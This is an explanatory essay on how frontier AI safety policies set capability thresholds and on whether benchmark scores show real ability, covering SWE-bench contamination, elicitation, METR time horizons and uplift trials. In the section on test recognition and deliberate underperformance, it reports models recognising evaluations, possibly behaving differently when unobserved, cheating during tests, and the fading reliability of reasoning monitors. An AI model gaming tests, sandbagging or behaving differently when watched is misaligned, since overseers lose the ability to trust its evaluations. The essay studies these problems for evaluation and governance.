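In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. This was the most drastic of the three decisions, and Anthropic's policy had no cutoff for hacking ability.

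Anthropic's policy once had something close to a capability threshold for hacking. Under the 2024 cutoff, success in two of six classes of expert hacking task would have counted towards ASL-3, and a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in major operating systems would almost certainly have passed. In October 2024, Anthropic moved hacking to a list of abilities that "require significant investigation", as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recounts. The system card for Opus 4 later recorded the first time a Claude model had broken into a test network without help, but this had no formal consequence because there was no threshold. The July 2026 policy still lists no capability threshold for hacking.

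Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned restricting access or releasing in phases as possible responses to a model with advanced hacking skills, and Anthropic handled Mythos Preview in much the same way. However, it had not foreseen when it would need to take these steps. OpenAI's threshold, which is defined in words, would have worked better as a trigger here, since the model's record seems to fit OpenAI's High level and comes close to Critical.

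Biology test results had meanwhile come to have little effect on Anthropic's decisions. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model reached the top of many of Anthropic's tests and had probably crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but that Anthropic still judged catastrophic risk to be low. This was the first announced crossing of that threshold, or the nearest thing to one, but it changed little in practice because Anthropic had been using the matching safeguards since Opus 4.

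Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. The old buffer was meant to cover such jumps. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, seven months is almost a fivefold rise, so a sixfold buffer would have barely covered it, and only if Anthropic had known where to set the warning level. In June, Anthropic gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

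In more recent decisions, Anthropic has often compared a new model with an earlier one. It gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8, partly because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5. This method is quick and usually sensible, but it can let risk grow through a series of small increases, as Raman and colleagues warned. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons guards against this by comparing what people can do with a model's help to what they could do with the best AI of 2023.

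### Can a company bind itself?

Anthropic argues that acting on Opus 4 before it was sure showed the system working. The policy allowed it to use stronger safeguards than a model might need, and doing so early gave it time to improve them. Anthropic also credits the policy with pushing it to develop better screening programs, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, similarly describes the idea's first goal as making a company hurry to build certain safeguards because it can't train a certain model without them. If the purpose is to speed up work on safeguards, the difference between a score of 2.53 and one of 2.8 matters little.

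Critics reply that a trigger doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made this charge on the day Opus 4 launched, and the policy's own log supports a good part of it. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, less than two months before the launch. Eight days before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that too few people could do this to affect the risk much. That may be true, but the timing made it look as if Anthropic had loosened the standard because it was about to have to meet it.

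The 2026 rewrite went further by narrowing the commitment to pause. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models, whatever its competitors did. The current policy commits it to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Otherwise, pausing is optional. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones take the lead, and that some of the safeguards it had imagined for higher levels may be impossible without government help.

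GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. It also notes that the new public reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and withholds important information, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for it.

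Both sides have a case, but they are mostly talking about different commitments. The policy constrained Anthropic in May 2025, and cost it money, because the company had decided beforehand who would bear the burden of proof. Anthropic withdrew the harder promises before they could force a pause. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and its board approves them, much as in 2023. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but even that law lets them choose the thresholds.

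Going back to numbers would make it easier to see when a company changes its limits or fails to meet them, though it would not prevent the changes. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (quoted by Raman and colleagues). Anthropic could report that it had once tested three days late because its policy specified a three-month limit. Its current policy calls for an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, so nobody outside the company can tell when that analysis is overdue.

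## Do test scores show what a model can do?

Every benchmark cutoff relies on a model's score reflecting what people could do with the model outside the test. The score can be too high if the test answers were in the training data, or too low if the testers gave the model poor tools.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers.

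OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem's tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for.

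Those 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions could score no more than about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months earlier. A rule with a cutoff of 85 per cent might never have applied to such a model, however good it was.

Leaked answers raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which were worth six points of its score. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that was added in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that option, although the problem description did not. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

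OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder leaks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older benchmark "flawed".

Hacking tests have similar problems. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for its previous best model at hacking. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 per cent, up from 30.3. Both benchmarks test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits, yet a cutoff of 90 per cent would have flagged Astra only on ExploitBench. ExploitBench also can't measure any further improvement. Because Astra might have learned about the older flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test around flaws from June to August 2026. That helps until developers train models on data from that summer.

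### Averages and repeated tries

A model with a high average score can still be unreliable. Suppose two models each average 90 per cent on a test that they take ten times. One gets the same 90 per cent of the questions right every time. The other has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right on each run, so it gets only about 35 per cent of them right all ten times.

Whether this inconsistency makes a model less dangerous depends on the kind of misuse. A novice following a laboratory protocol needs every step to be right. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 97 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole protocol right only 54 per cent of the time. A hacker can keep trying until something works. If each try has a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 independent tries give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. An average success rate would therefore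 exaggerate the danger from the novice and understate the danger from the hacker.

Repeated tries aren't independent, though. METR ran GPT-5 several times on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More tries would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

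### Getting the most out of a model

A model may score low only because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Bringing out that ability, called elicitation, includes giving the model tools, letting it reason for longer and sometimes training it further.

Reasoning time makes a large difference to test scores. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. With tools and written reasoning, the older GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take people more than two hours. The tasks are different, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much reasoning adds, but a tester who cut reasoning short would badly underrate a model.

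A model's test score also depends on its tools. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set before the main test, then checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so older scores are hard to compare with newer ones.

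A little further training can also raise a score, as fine-tuning did for a small model on school mathematics. For dangerous subjects, the main worry is that an attacker could train away a model's refusals. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes on some tests, which gives an upper bound on the score. This is sensible for a filter, but it will produce some false alarms, since a model may refuse questions it couldn't have answered.

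### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed such signs. A year later, Apollo Research, an outside tester, found them in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more of these signs in that model than in its predecessor.

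A model's ability to recognise tests is mainly a problem for tests of conduct, such as whether it breaks rules when it appears to be unsupervised. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A capability score goes wrong in this way only if the model also performs worse on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this, and in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) METR judged it unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which would have raised the score if nobody had noticed. The lack of evidence for deliberate underperformance is reassuring about GPT-5, but the method works only if people or other models can read the reasoning, and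 Pachocki says such monitoring is becoming less reliable.

### Do high scores mean real help?

Two randomised trials published in February 2026 tested how much language models help novices in biology, and they came to quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the novices worked on a computer. One group used only the internet, and the other also had language models. These are the average scores on three of the tests:

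| Test | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, making it roughly 3.5 times as high. (The trial's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is slightly higher.) Novices with models often matched or beat experts. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This matters for cutoffs because Anthropic had used long virology tasks as evidence that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a model can do well on such tasks without improving a novice's work.

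The other trial took place in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) calls it the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Access to language models did not increase the share of novices who completed the tasks, although it helped them start the protocols and get further through them. Those who used the models more did not do better, and their confidence in the models' usefulness fell between the second week and the eighth.

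One explanation is that benchmark questions come from experts and use technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a bad answer. The trial shows that a large gain on written questions can come with little or no gain in laboratory work. It used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that current models would fail to help.

Hacking tests are closer to real conditions, because the model can do the work itself and a computer can check whether an exploit runs. Mythos Preview's exploits worked on widely used software. The tests still leave out some obstacles, such as defenders who notice the attack, so even these scores are better evidence of skill than of likely damage.

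High scores don't guarantee good results in ordinary work either. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to give scores a practical meaning is METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than the person.

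METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes people t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β, in minutes. For example, if α is 5.6 and β is 0.7, the horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 65 minutes.

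The horizon has grown very quickly.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public model, on newer and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

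When METR (2026) revised the measure in January, it put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about 6.4 months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it had shortened to about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and after Opus 4.6 she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess. Opus 4.6's estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for models than the old ones.

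METR's time horizons could also be wrong because of the people it timed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if these people were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. So a regulator could rely on the trend for planning, but a cutoff set at a horizon of, say, 24 hours might take effect four months too early or too late.

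Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 older tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports using the measure for stronger models.

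A model with a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't necessarily have a long one in other areas. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but horizons of very different lengths. A regulator therefore can't infer from a 27-hour software horizon how much a model would help someone working with a virus.

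Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that can mostly be scored by a computer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with what OpenAI and Google report from their own internal use. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR had also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

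### Why measuring is getting harder

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones as models improved, as METR (2026) explained in February. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. Long tasks are scarce, and the figures for how long people take on them are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. Across the older set, METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29 per cent of tasks.

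New tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and cost nearly $1 million at $300 an hour. If the length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 32 hours within weeks.

Computers also can't check much of the work that matters for AI research, so METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks reveal weaknesses that the 27-hour figure doesn't capture, but people have to grade them, which is slower and less consistent than automatic grading.

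### What better measurement costs

Using several tests reduces the number of dangerous models missed. Suppose each of three tests misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If a flag on any one test leads to a closer look, fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models are missed, but 27 per cent of harmless ones need a closer look. In practice the gain is smaller, because the tests share weaknesses, such as failing to draw out a model's full abilities. Combining the scores into one, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does, is useful for comparing models over time but less suitable for a danger threshold, since a model could be exceptional at hacking and ordinary at everything else.

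Human trials directly measure how much a model helps people, but they are slow. The results of the laboratory trial appeared more than half a year after the models it tested. METR is trying a faster design that gives every participant the same task and randomly assigns each one a model. In its pilot, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This shows how much better one model is than another, but setting a danger threshold also requires comparison with a group working without AI. Even this faster study came out after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

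Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a particular result, but they have limited staff, and developers control what they can see and publish. METR needs at least one or two weeks per model, and by September 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is a threshold in the company's own policy, but readers can't check most of the evidence for this finding.

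A safety margin is the easiest fix to write into a rule, but it can make the rule take effect months too early. Suppose a regulator believed that models became dangerous at a 40-hour horizon and tested them every 3.6 months. The true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, and the next model's could be double that. To be safe, the regulator would have to act at a measured horizon of 40 / (2.3 × 2), or about 8.7 hours. If the measurement was accurate, that would be nearly eight months too early. This may be acceptable if the threshold only triggers extra testing, but a ban on release would keep a useful model off the market for that long. The regulator would also need evidence for the 40-hour figure, and nobody has yet shown at what horizon a model becomes dangerous.
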